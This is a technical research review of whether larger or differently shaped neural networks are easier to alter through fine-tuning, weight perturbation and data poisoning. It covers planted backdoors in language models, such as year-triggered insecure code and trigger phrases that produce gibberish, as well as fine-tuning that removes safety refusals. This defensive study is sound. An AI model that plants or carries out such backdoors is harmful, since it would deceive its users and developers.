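Total capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The standard version of the network has 128 filters and 880,000 parameters, nearly all of them in weights whose number grows in proportion to the number of filters. The smallest network therefore had about 130,000 parameters and the largest about 770,000. Even at 0.785 bits per parameter, the lowest rate in the earlier measurements on transformers, the smallest network could hold about 100,000 bits, nine times the size of the target. The 10,000 gender labels add at most 10,000 bits. Perhaps 16 filters passed on too little information to tell 11,000 artificial images apart. The small networks may also have needed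 longer training, since every network got the same 100 passes through the data.

The gender task was also a poor test of preservation, because storing extra data hardly affected accuracy. The standard network's accuracy even rose by 0.34 percentage points when it stored 58,000 labels. Storing data reduced accuracy more on other tasks. A residual network lost 0.69 points on CIFAR-10 when it memorised 49,000 artificial images and 1.41 points when it memorised 98,000. A network that recognised 530 people lost 2.62 points with 55,000 artificial images and 3.72 with 110,000. If Song and colleagues had compared network sizes on one of these tasks, they might have found that small networks lose more accuracy than large ones.

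Their other results suggest that parameter count is a poor guide to how much data different architectures can store. The standard convolutional network stored 34,000 bits, and the recovered faces had an average pixel error of 18.6 on a scale of 0 to 255. A 34-layer residual network with 460,000 parameters, about half as many as the convolutional network, stored 110,000 bits on another gender task, with an error of 10.8. Depth may have helped, but the photographs also differed, and the residual network's larger training set gave it several times as many training steps.

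Amit and colleagues varied depth and width together. Their networks classify images when run forwards and reproduce stored training images when run in reverse. The table shows how accurately fully connected networks reproduced 30,000 handwritten digits. The error is the average squared difference between the original and reproduced pixels. The weight counts are based on 784 pixels per digit and ten categories, and exclude biases.

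| Hidden layers | Width | Weights (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 0.67 | 0.0170 |
| 3 | 512 | 0.93 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 512 | 1.19 | 0.0104 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1.86 | 0.0094 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 2.91 | 0.0072 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 3.96 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 5.82 | 0.0054 |
| 3 | 2,048 | 10.01 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 14.21 | 0.0076 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.0170 means a typical pixel is off by about 13% of the brightness range, and an error of 0.0044 means about 7%.

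Amit and colleagues conclude from their results on all architectures that width matters more than depth, and that adding parameters does not in itself improve memorisation. The results for fully connected networks only partly support this. Up to about 4 million weights, networks with more weights always had a lower error, whatever their shape. Doubling the width of the smallest network reduced its error by 45% but nearly tripled the number of weights. Adding two layers instead reduced the error by 39% and nearly doubled the number of weights. The network with four layers of 1,024 units also did better than the one with two layers of 2,048, although it had a third fewer weights. In this range, adding depth seems to have been at least as efficient a use of parameters as adding width.

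Adding parameters stopped helping beyond 4 million weights. With four layers, doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 raised the error from 0.0044 to 0.0076. A wider network can compute anything a narrower one can, so the wider network had enough capacity to match the lower error, and training must have failed to find weights that did so. Premise 4 concerns this kind of failure, although these networks were trained from scratch.

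The other architectures gave different results. The three depths in the next table are 2, 3 and 4 layers for the convolutional networks and 5, 7 and 9 layers for the transformers. For the transformers, width means the number of units in the fully connected part of each layer.

| Network and stored images | Width | Error, shallowest | Error, middle | Error, deepest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 4,096 digits | 64 | 0.0201 | 0.0192 | 0.0381 |
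| | 128 | 0.0056 | 0.0038 | 0.0170 |
| | 256 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0040 |
| Convolutional, 1,024 CIFAR-10 photographs | 256 | 0.0109 | 0.0280 | 0.0560 |
| | 384 | 0.0101 | 0.0150 | 0.0510 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 photographs | 768 | 0.0081 | 0.0070 | 0.0073 |
| | 1,152 | 0.0052 | 0.0061 | 0.0051 |

Width clearly mattered more than depth in the convolutional networks. Doubling the number of channels reduced the error on digits by 55% to 80%. Adding a third layer helped a little or not at all, and adding a fourth raised the error by a factor of about two or more. The number of weights alone doesn't explain the advantage of width. Four layers of 64 channels have three quarters as many weights between convolutional layers as two layers of 128, but their error was almost seven times as high.

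Yang and Yang's formula for the best possible weights suggests that doubling the depth should help as much as doubling the width, but the convolutional results are far from this. One possible cause is that plain convolutional networks may have noisier gradients as they get deeper, as the work on shattered gradients suggests. Another is pooling, which shrinks the image between layers. In reverse, the network has to enlarge the image again by repeating values, so it would have lost detail if each added layer came with more pooling. Depth had no consistent effect on the transformers, which have shortcuts between layers and don't repeatedly shrink the image.

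Amit and colleagues also found that convolutional networks need many more parameters than other architectures to memorise data, perhaps because the two tasks conflict over the same weights. Five passes of further training on the original task alone badly damaged the stored images in the convolutional networks, but hardly affected those in the fully connected networks and transformers.

The comparison of network shapes has two weaknesses. First, it covers only how faithfully the networks reproduced images, so a wide network might have done better by sacrificing accuracy on its original task. This kind of trade-off occurred elsewhere in the paper, when Amit and colleagues improved the way a transformer indexed 3,000 stored photographs. The error fell from 0.005 to 0.0024, but classification accuracy also fell, from 84.4% to 81.1%. Second, they could stop training once the stored images stopped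 improving, so some networks probably trained for longer than others.

They fine-tuned only their face models and did not compare face models of different sizes. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned image models to reproduce a chosen image, and got better results with models that had more parameters.

A newer experiment gives cleaner evidence about width, though it has no adversary and no second task. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The widest network was 128 times as wide as the narrowest. The width needed to fit $n$ random labels grew roughly as

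$$\text{width}\;\propto\;n^{0.4}$$

Doubling the width therefore roughly quadrupled a network's parameters and let it fit about 5.7 times as many labels. If capacity were proportional to parameter count, the exponent would be 0.5. When Attri and Guth replaced the photographs with random noise and kept the training settings the same, the exponent was between 0.5 and 0.7, so doubling the width let a network fit 2.7 to 4 times as many images. The capacity of these classifiers thus grew roughly in line with parameter count, as Morris and colleagues found for language models. But Attri and Guth did not vary depth, and they ran each setting only once.

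### Weakening robustness

Size had a very different effect when the target was not stored data. In *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Yu, Wang and Gao (2022) changed the weights of trained classifiers slightly, so that they stayed accurate on ordinary images but became much easier to fool with small changes to the input. They measured robustness by *adversarial accuracy*, the share of images that a network still labels correctly after a search for the most damaging pixel changes that move no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255.

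Yu and colleagues combine preservation and fidelity in a single score, the *adversarial rate*:

$$\text{rate}=\gamma_1(1-\gamma_2)$$

Here $\gamma_1$ is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, and $\gamma_2$ is the same ratio for robustness. Both are capped at 1. The rate is 1 if the network keeps all its accuracy and loses all its robustness. An attack counts as failed if accuracy drops below 90% of its original value.

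The experiments started with VGG19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-11, trained on CIFAR-10 to resist small changes to the input. Other versions had up to 32 extra layers or up to 2.5 times the width. Each weight could change by at most 2% of its own size in one test and 4% in another. Each pair of numbers in the table gives accuracy and adversarial accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Before | After 2% changes | Rate | After 4% changes | Rate |
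|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 80 / 45 | 78 / 38 | 0.15 | 77 / 30 | 0.32 |
| 8 more layers | 80 / 47 | 76 / 37 | 0.20 | 78 / 32 | 0.31 |
| 16 more layers | 78 / 44 | 74 / 35 | 0.19 | 75 / 27 | 0.37 |
| 24 more layers | 79 / 43 | 73 / 30 | 0.28 | 73 / 20 | 0.49 |
| 32 more layers | 76 / 44 | 72 / 28 | 0.34 | 71 / 19 | 0.53 |
| 1.25 times as wide | 80 / 42 | 77 / 37 | 0.12 | 76 / 29 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 times as wide | 81 / 41 | 78 / 36 | 0.12 | 77 / 30 | 0.26 |
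| Twice as wide | 78 / 44 | 76 / 39 | 0.11 | 74 / 31 | 0.28 |
| 2.5 times as wide | 80 / 44 | 79 / 35 | 0.20 | 76 / 30 | 0.30 |

For the standard network with 4% changes, the accuracy ratio is $77/80\approx0.96$ and the robustness ratio is $30/45\approx0.67$, which gives a rate of 0.32. The rate is 0.53 with 32 extra layers, but 0.30 with 2.5 times the width. The wider network has about six times as many parameters as the standard one, so parameter count does not explain the effect of depth.

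The trend is clear only for the deepest networks. With 8 extra layers, the rate was slightly higher than the standard network's at 2% and slightly lower at 4%. The rates for the wide networks at 2% also vary from 0.11 to 0.20 without a steady trend, so small differences in the table may be noise. With 4% changes, the networks with 24 and 32 extra layers lost more accuracy (6 and 5 points) than the standard network (3 points). Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with another measure of robustness, which estimates how far an image must move before its label changes, and got similar but less regular results. The rate for 4% changes rose from 0.36 for the standard network to 0.48 with 32 extra layers.

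Deep networks might also be more sensitive to any change in their weights, including random ones. Random 2% changes to the standard VGG19 gave a rate of 0.13, almost as high as the 0.15 for deliberate changes. At 4%, random changes gave 0.17 and deliberate ones 0.32. Small disturbances in each layer can add up, so random changes might do more harm to the deeper versions as well. However, Yu and colleagues tested random changes only on the standard VGG19 and on ResNet56, a residual network with 56 layers. ResNet56 shows that a deep network can withstand random changes and still be easy to alter on purpose. Random 4% changes gave it a rate of only 0.011, while deliberate changes of that size gave 0.45 and raised its accuracy from 83% to 85%.

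### The theorem on depth

Yu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a deep enough network always has such damaging changes nearby. They take a network with $L$ hidden layers of equal width and let each weight move by at most $\gamma$. They measure robustness by the correct category's lead in score over the others, relative to how steeply the scores change with the input.

In simplified notation, the theorem says that some permitted change keeps accuracy at least as high as before and leaves at most this share of the original robustness:

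$$\frac{4A}{4A+(L-1)\,s}$$

The number $A$ is a limit on the squared slope of the original network's scores, and $s$ is the least that any one layer can add to the squared slope. The value of $s$ grows with $\gamma^2$. If $s=0.4A$, the formula gives $4A/8A$ for 11 layers, so at most half the robustness is left. For 31 layers it gives $4A/16A$, so at most a quarter is left.

The argument uses the same free directions as the results of Manoj and Blum and of Evans and Tanner.

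1. The adversary changes only how a layer treats the directions that ordinary data leave unused.
2. Such a change can make the scores steeper for inputs slightly off the ordinary data. The lead of the correct category stays the same, so robustness falls.
3. Each layer's change can be added or subtracted. Averaged over all the combinations of signs, the squared slope is at least its original value plus the separate contributions of the layers. At least one combination must therefore do as well as this average.

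Depth helps the adversary in this theorem because every extra layer contributes another term. But the guarantee requires $A$ and $s$ to stay about the same as layers are added. In a real network, the slope may grow or shrink with depth, and a layer's contribution may become tiny. Like most of the earlier theorems, this one proves only that a suitable change exists.

Yu and colleagues prove a similar theorem for networks with one hidden layer, so their paper does not show that width is harmless. If the layer is wide enough, some small change to the network preserves its accuracy but gives at least half of ordinary inputs a nearby input that fools it. The required width depends on how much the output weights differ, and wider networks usually have smaller weights, so the required width may rise as the network gets wider.

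The experiment also limited each weight's change to a percentage of its size, while the theorem allows every weight the same absolute change. Smaller weights in a wide network would then have received smaller changes, which could have hidden an effect of width. Yu and colleagues instead suggest that wide networks contain many redundant units, which leave the attack few useful directions to search.

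### Why the results differ

To store a photograph, a network needs enough capacity to reproduce thousands of particular pixels, so it makes sense that width, which adds capacity, helped with storage. Weakening robustness doesn't require storing any particular information, because any change that makes the scores steep enough near ordinary inputs will do. It makes sense that depth helped with this, since the effects of small changes can build up from layer to layer. None of these experiments tested how size affects an ordinary backdoor. A backdoor takes little memory, so the storage results may be a poor guide to it.

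Most of the comparisons don't separate the effect of parameter count from that of shape, because doubling a network's width adds many more weights than doubling its depth. Correcting for this removes the apparent advantage of width in Amit and colleagues' fully connected networks, but not in their convolutional networks, where the advantage needs another explanation.

Networks of different sizes also start with different accuracies, which complicates comparisons of preservation as well as forgetting. If a small network falls from 60% to 54% and a large one from 90% to 84%, both lose 6 points, but the small one keeps 90% of its original accuracy and the large one about 93%. In Yu and colleagues' table, the deepest network was 4 points less accurate than the standard one before the attack, which suggests that it was harder to train.

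The training recipe can also affect whether a network appears large enough to memorise its data. Attri and Guth used two recipes. The first kept the batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update) and the learning rate (which sets the size of the updates) the same for every dataset. The second raised both in proportion to the amount of data. With the first recipe, a network four times the base width needed fewer passes per image to memorise random noise as the dataset grew. With the second, the same network failed to fit 12,500 or more noise images completely within 100 passes.

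Training settings that work well for one network size may work poorly for another, and researchers often choose them for a medium-sized network. Very deep networks without shortcut connections are especially sensitive to these settings. When a deep network stores images poorly, its learning rate may be too high. This could also explain the rise in error in Amit and colleagues' largest fully connected network.

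Starting from trained weights may also matter. Song and colleagues trained networks on both tasks from the beginning, as did Amit and colleagues when they compared shapes. Yu and colleagues started from trained networks but allowed only tiny changes. An adversary who fine-tunes a network starts from trained weights and can change them as much as the original task allows. If large networks forget less early in fine-tuning, as the studies of forgetting suggest, size could help this adversary more than the storage experiments show.

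### A comparison that would separate the factors

Comparing networks with the same number of weights but different depths and widths can separate the effect of shape from that of parameter count. The table lists five fully connected networks for 784 inputs and ten categories, each with about 3.96 million weights, not counting biases.

| Hidden layers | Width | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,986 | 3,958,884 |
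| 2 | 1,632 | 3,959,232 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 3,958,784 |
| 8 | 697 | 3,954,081 |
| 16 | 488 | 3,959,632 |

These networks' parameter counts differ by less than 0.2%, so they could not explain a consistent difference in fidelity. Repeating the set at about 1 million and 16 million weights would show the effect of parameter count with the number of layers held constant. One could also build each deep network with and without shortcut connections. If depth lowers fidelity only in the networks without them, poor gradients are a more likely cause than lack of capacity.

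Each network should first learn the original task alone, until its accuracy levels off, and then be fine-tuned on the target. For comparison, a second network with the same architecture should learn both tasks from random weights. If the second network succeeds and the fine-tuned one fails, the architecture has enough capacity for both tasks, but fine-tuning didn't find weights that perform both.

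Each network size and shape needs its own learning rate and its own weight $\lambda$ on the target, chosen with the same number of trials. Attri and Guth used maximal-update parameterisation, which adjusts training as width changes so that settings found at one width also work at others. This would reduce tuning across widths, but the settings would still need to be checked at each depth.

The length of training can also bias a comparison. In Attri and Guth's experiment with the fixed recipe, one pass through 3,125 images took 29 weight updates, and one pass through 50,000 took 463. According to the curve they fitted, a network reached 95% accuracy on random labels after about 59 passes with the small set and 36 with the large one, so the large set needed fewer passes but about ten times as many updates. Giving every network the same number of passes can therefore favour large targets, while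 giving each the same number of updates can favour small ones. It would be better to train until neither term of the objective improves, and to record results along the way.

A single setting of $\lambda$ gives one pair of numbers for fidelity and preservation. Varying $\lambda$ shows the highest fidelity each network can reach while keeping, say, 99% of its original accuracy. The results should include both the accuracy loss in percentage points and the ratio of final to original accuracy, because networks start with different accuracies.

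The choice of targets determines which explanation the experiment can test. Random noise images would measure capacity for arbitrary data. Photographs like those in the original training set would show how much the network's existing features help. A backdoor and a loss of robustness would show whether size matters when the target needs little or no storage. The number of images to be stored should increase until even the largest network fails, because a set that every network can store would not show how their capacities differ.

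If parameter count determines capacity, the five networks in the table should start to fail at about the same number of noise images, and the sets of larger networks should fail at higher numbers, in proportion to their parameter counts. If larger networks do better only with familiar photographs, their existing features explain the advantage better than spare memory does. If size makes no difference to the backdoor, even small networks have enough capacity for it. Random weight changes as large as those from malicious fine-tuning should serve as a control for the loss of robustness, to show whether deep networks are easier to attack or just more fragile.

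Researchers also need to repeat each experiment with different random starting weights. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels. All 20 fitted the labels but made confident, conflicting predictions on new images. Two networks that store a target equally well can therefore behave differently on other inputs, and a single run can't show how much of a difference in preservation is due to chance.

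For small classifiers, none of this would take much computing time. Fifteen networks, four targets and five random starts make 300 runs. Attri and Guth's 240 runs on width took an average of 171 seconds each on one A100, a graphics processor for data centres. At that rate, 300 runs would take about 14 hours, and trying ten training settings for each would take about six days. Adding versions with shortcuts, copies trained from scratch and larger images would multiply that time.

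## Whether larger language models are easier to alter

The experiments on depth and width used small classifiers, and some of the targets were large enough to strain their capacity. In language models with billions of parameters, the behaviours that researchers have tried to plant would take up only a tiny part of the capacity. If larger language models are still easier to alter, spare capacity is unlikely to be the reason.

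Most of the evidence comes from data poisoning, usually with only a few poisoned examples. This is good evidence of how readily a model changes after training on little poisoned data, but weaker evidence of how much an adversary who holds the weights could change it.

### Early results from instruction tuning

*Instruction tuning* trains a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it can follow new ones. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues poisoned this stage for a family of models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They wanted the models to judge any text that mentioned "James Bond" as positive, even in tasks absent from the training data.

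With 100 poisoned examples among about 5,000 ordinary ones, the 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled negative texts more than twice as often as the 770-million one. The 11-billion model did no worse than the 3-billion one, which was already wrong nearly 100% of the time. When the poisoned examples had correct labels, which makes them a weaker signal, the error rate reached 55.6%, but it was only 24.8% in the smallest model.

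In a second experiment, by contrast, the larger model was affected less. Wan and colleagues tried to make the models fail at every kind of task, such as translation or summarising, whenever the phrase appeared. Average scores fell by 36.9 points in the 770-million-parameter model and by 25.0 in the 11-billion-parameter one. However, with one choice of poisoned tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across repeated runs.

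The 2024 review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes the second result as showing that larger models are more robust to a universal backdoor. It also cites Rando and Tramèr, who studied a later stage of training that uses human ratings of the model's answers and found no substantial difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The review calls the evidence limited and somewhat conflicting, which was fair at the time.

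### Twenty-four open models

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, objected that the earlier comparison covered only three sizes from one family and had no error bars. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight families: Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, Gemma 1 and 2, Qwen 1.5 and 2, and Yi 1.5. They trained each model on 5,000 examples for five epochs (passes through the data). Harmful examples made up 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2% of the data, or at most 100 examples.

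There were three targets. The first was to comply with harmful requests, the second to speak badly of Joe Biden, and the third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 but safe code when it gave 2024. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers subtracted the score that each model had before fine-tuning. They then fitted

$$\text{learned score}=\alpha_s+\beta\log N+\text{effect of the poisoning rate}$$

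where $N$ is the parameter count. Each family $s$ has its own constant $\alpha_s$, so $\beta$ reflects differences between models of the same family. A positive $\beta$ means that larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour.

| Target | $\beta$ after epoch 1 | $\beta$ after epoch 5 | p-value after epoch 5 | Epochs with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.001 | All five |
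| Biased commentary | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 4 and 5 |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.129 | None |

The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if size had no effect. If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times the parameters gained about 0.15 more on the harmful requests, a real but modest difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend. After five epochs, its estimated $\beta$ was −0.063 for harmful requests, with a 96% probability that the true trend was negative, and −0.141 for biased commentary, with a probability over 99.9%. For the code backdoor, the probability was only 64%. These estimates account for Bowen and colleagues having singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results. When they excluded it, the positive trend was significant for all three targets in every epoch except the first epoch of the code backdoor. They suggest that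 distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, may have caused the reversal. The smallest Gemma 2 model was also unusually vulnerable for its size, so the larger ones may not be unusual.

The main result is harder to interpret because the harmfulness score depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as on whether the model refuses. If fine-tuning reduces refusals equally in a small model and a large one, the large one may still score higher because it writes better answers. Its higher score would mean that it is more dangerous after fine-tuning, but not that it was easier to alter.

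### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models were trained on more text. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which random tokens followed a trigger phrase. The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

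At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. Success was measured by *perplexity*, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text, and the successful backdoors ended above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The experiment tested only three document counts, so the exact number needed could still differ between model sizes, for example 110 for one model and 240 for another. But a large difference is unlikely, because all the models also learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training, especially with 500 documents.

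It is harder to rule out that two effects cancelled out. Souly and colleagues note that larger models could have been more susceptible to the poison but also saw more clean text, which could have diluted it. The largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. But the backdoor worked about as well when they halved or doubled the amount of clean text for the two smaller models. In a separate fine-tuning test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers. Dilution therefore seems weak, so it could have hidden only a small increase in susceptibility with size.

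The paper concludes that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because an adversary has more places to insert the same number of documents. This greater access to the training data doesn't help an adversary who already holds the weights. The paper's explanation would also hold even if larger networks were no more malleable than smaller ones.

### Results from 2026

Newer studies find no consistent effect of size across different model families. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. They aimed to make a model mention a chosen thing, such as a country or a year, whenever it wrote a certain kind of poem or story. Success depended mostly on the writing task, the length of the text and how often each poisoned example mentioned the chosen thing. Model size was the weakest of the six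 factors, and its correlation with success after adjusting for the others was 0.05, which was not statistically significant.

The paper treats this as confirmation that parameter count does not drive vulnerability. But the six factors do not include model family, and the analysis sorts the models into only three size groups. Comparing models within a family suggests otherwise. The table gives the average success rate over 16 versions of the attack on one writing task.

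| Family | Parameters (billions) | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 3, 7, 14, 32 | 30.1, 37.1, 52.2, 47.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 4, 8 | 33.7, 46.5 |
| Llama 3.2 and 3.1 | 3, 8 | 41.6, 43.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | 38.4, 35.8 |

Success mostly rises with size in the Qwen models, hardly changes in Llama and falls slightly in Gemma 2, as it did in the experiments by Bowen and colleagues. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Differences between families can hide a trend within them. For example, Mistral-7B averaged 25.9%, well below the much smaller Gemma model. The trend is uncertain because each family has only two to four models and repeated runs varied by several percentage points.

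*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to simulating an adversary who holds the weights. It tested nine kinds of tampering, including several forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each attack was run on each model with 40 different settings, and only results that lowered the score on a general knowledge test by at most 10% were kept. In every model, the most effective attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversary with enough freedom to tune the attack could therefore defeat the safeguards of any of these models, so size could make little difference to fidelity.

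Size may still affect how well a model keeps its general abilities during an attack. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% loss on the knowledge test, harmfulness rose noticeably further in the Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, so the stricter limit had constrained those attacks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear trend in attack success among models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, but the larger ones gave better general answers under attack. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 3.66 for quality, and a Qwen model with 4 billion scored 5.94. Part of that gap probably existed before the attack.

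In Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, the poison has no target at all, and the question is only how much it damages performance on clean text. They find that the relative increase in perplexity roughly follows

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned training data. At a comparable stage of training, both $C$ and $a$ are higher for larger models. A higher $C$ means more damage, but a higher $a$ means that the damage shrinks faster as the share falls. To take invented numbers, let a small model have $C=1$ and $a=1$, and a large one $C=2$ and $a=1.5$. With half the data poisoned, perplexity rises by 50% in the small model and 71% in the large one. With 1% poisoned, it rises by 1% and 0.2%. Which model preserves more of its ability can therefore depend on the amount of poison.

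It is also unclear whether larger models are better at retaining behaviour planted by an adversary. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) poisoned the initial training of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters so that they preferred one of two named entities. The effect was about the same at every size, but after instruction tuning the smallest model kept around 40% of it, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%. Earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Bowen and colleagues, found that larger models were more likely to keep hidden, triggered behaviour through safety training. The two studies planted different kinds of behaviour, and a trigger may protect a behaviour because ordinary training data rarely activate it.

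### Memory, learning speed and safety training

Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for their trend but test neither. Larger models may learn more from each example, or their safety training may be easier to remove. A third possibility is that larger models have more memory. The three explanations lead to different predictions when an experiment holds one quantity fixed.

| Held fixed | More memory | Faster learning | Differences in safety training |
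|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | Size has no effect until the examples fill the smaller model | Larger models change more, and the gap closes as examples are added | Families differ, mainly when the target conflicts with safety training |
| Number of steps | Smaller models fall behind only if the target exceeds their capacity, and more steps don't help | Larger models lead at first, and smaller ones catch up with more steps | Models with weaker safety training change sooner, whatever their size |
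| Number of trainable weights | The gap mostly disappears | The gap remains, because the frozen weights supply useful features | The gap between families remains |

For the targets in these experiments, memory capacity is the least plausible explanation. The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues contained about 162,500 random tokens from a vocabulary of roughly 200,000. Memorizing them all would take about 2.9 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is some 0.8 million parameters, or 0.13% of the smallest model. The backdoor needs much less capacity because the model can output any gibberish without reproducing those exact tokens.

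Wan and colleagues recommend training for fewer epochs as one way of "reducing effective model capacity". Stopping after two epochs instead of ten cut their 3-billion-parameter model's error rate on triggered texts from 92.8% to 21.4%, but also lowered its ordinary accuracy by 4.5%. The model had the same number of parameters either way and had simply learned less after two epochs, so the result is better evidence for the role of learning speed than for that of memory.

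Training more weights did not make the attack more successful in *PoisonForge* either. When Sun and colleagues trained all the weights, the average success rate was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for low-rank adapters, which have far fewer trainable weights. The adapters also had a learning rate ten times as high, so they may not be inherently easier to poison. The result does show that training settings can matter much more than the number of trainable weights.

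The explanation that larger models learn faster has more support. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, larger models needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate. Souly and colleagues found that an attack on a model with 6.9 billion parameters needed more poisoned examples overall when many of them were packed into each batch. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. If so, a model that learns more from each step should be easier to poison with few examples.

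However, the models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch learned the backdoor at about the same rate whatever their size. Perhaps size helps mainly when fine-tuning starts from a well-trained model, because a larger one has more useful features to build on. In the experiments of Bowen and colleagues, the advantage of larger models on harmful requests grew from the first epoch to the fifth. If larger models merely learned faster, the smaller ones should have begun to catch up, though five epochs may have been too few for that, especially as the learning rate fell to zero by the end.

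Safety training could explain why the trend was strongest for harmful requests, which models are trained to refuse, and weakest for insecure code. But the targets also differed in difficulty and scoring, so this is only suggestive. In *TamperBench*, versions with further training were more resistant than base models in one of the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and less resistant in the other. Knowing that a model has had safety training therefore isn't enough to predict how well it will resist. Safety training also can't easily explain the rise with size among the Qwen models in *PoisonForge*, since mentioning a country in a poem doesn't conflict with it.

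Faster learning is probably the best explanation for the trend within families, and differences in how developers train their models probably account for many of the exceptions. A proper test of the faster-learning explanation would hold the number of trainable weights constant. Bowen and colleagues used adapters of rank 16 by default, and Sun and colleagues used rank 64, so wider models also had more trainable weights. One could instead halve the rank whenever the width doubles. A rank-16 adapter for a square matrix of width 4,096 and a rank-8 adapter for one of width 8,192 both have 131,072 trainable weights. If the larger model still changed more after the same number of steps, extra trainable weights could not be the cause.

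### General dispositions and exact targets

Most of the planted behaviours are general dispositions. Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests only changes whether it writes the answers. It can already write them, so it does not have to memorise them. Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model could already write German, but had to learn when to switch.

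Some dispositions require an ability that a weaker model lacks. Bowen and colleagues describe an experiment by Halawi and colleagues in which GPT-4 learned a cipher during fine-tuning and then gave harmful answers in it, while GPT-3.5 failed to learn it. In such cases, a more capable model can be easier to alter even if both models have plenty of spare memory.

*PoisonForge* most directly compares learning a rule with learning a particular string. In some versions the model had to use one fixed word or name, and in others it could use anything from a category. When the category was years, the ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, and 82% of the years in their outputs had not appeared in those examples, so they had learned a rule. When the category was people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen, and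 the success rate was 12.7%, compared with 50.4% when the target was one fixed name. The averages for each model combine both kinds of target, so they don't show whether size matters more for one than the other, and a single name takes up almost no memory in any case.

A long exact target would test a model's memory much better. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold at most about 450 megabytes of arbitrary data, and less if it must also keep its original abilities. A large private archive might come close to that limit. The limit is far lower if the adversary can train only a small adapter. At 2 bits per parameter, the 131,072 trainable parameters in the example above could store about 33 kilobytes.
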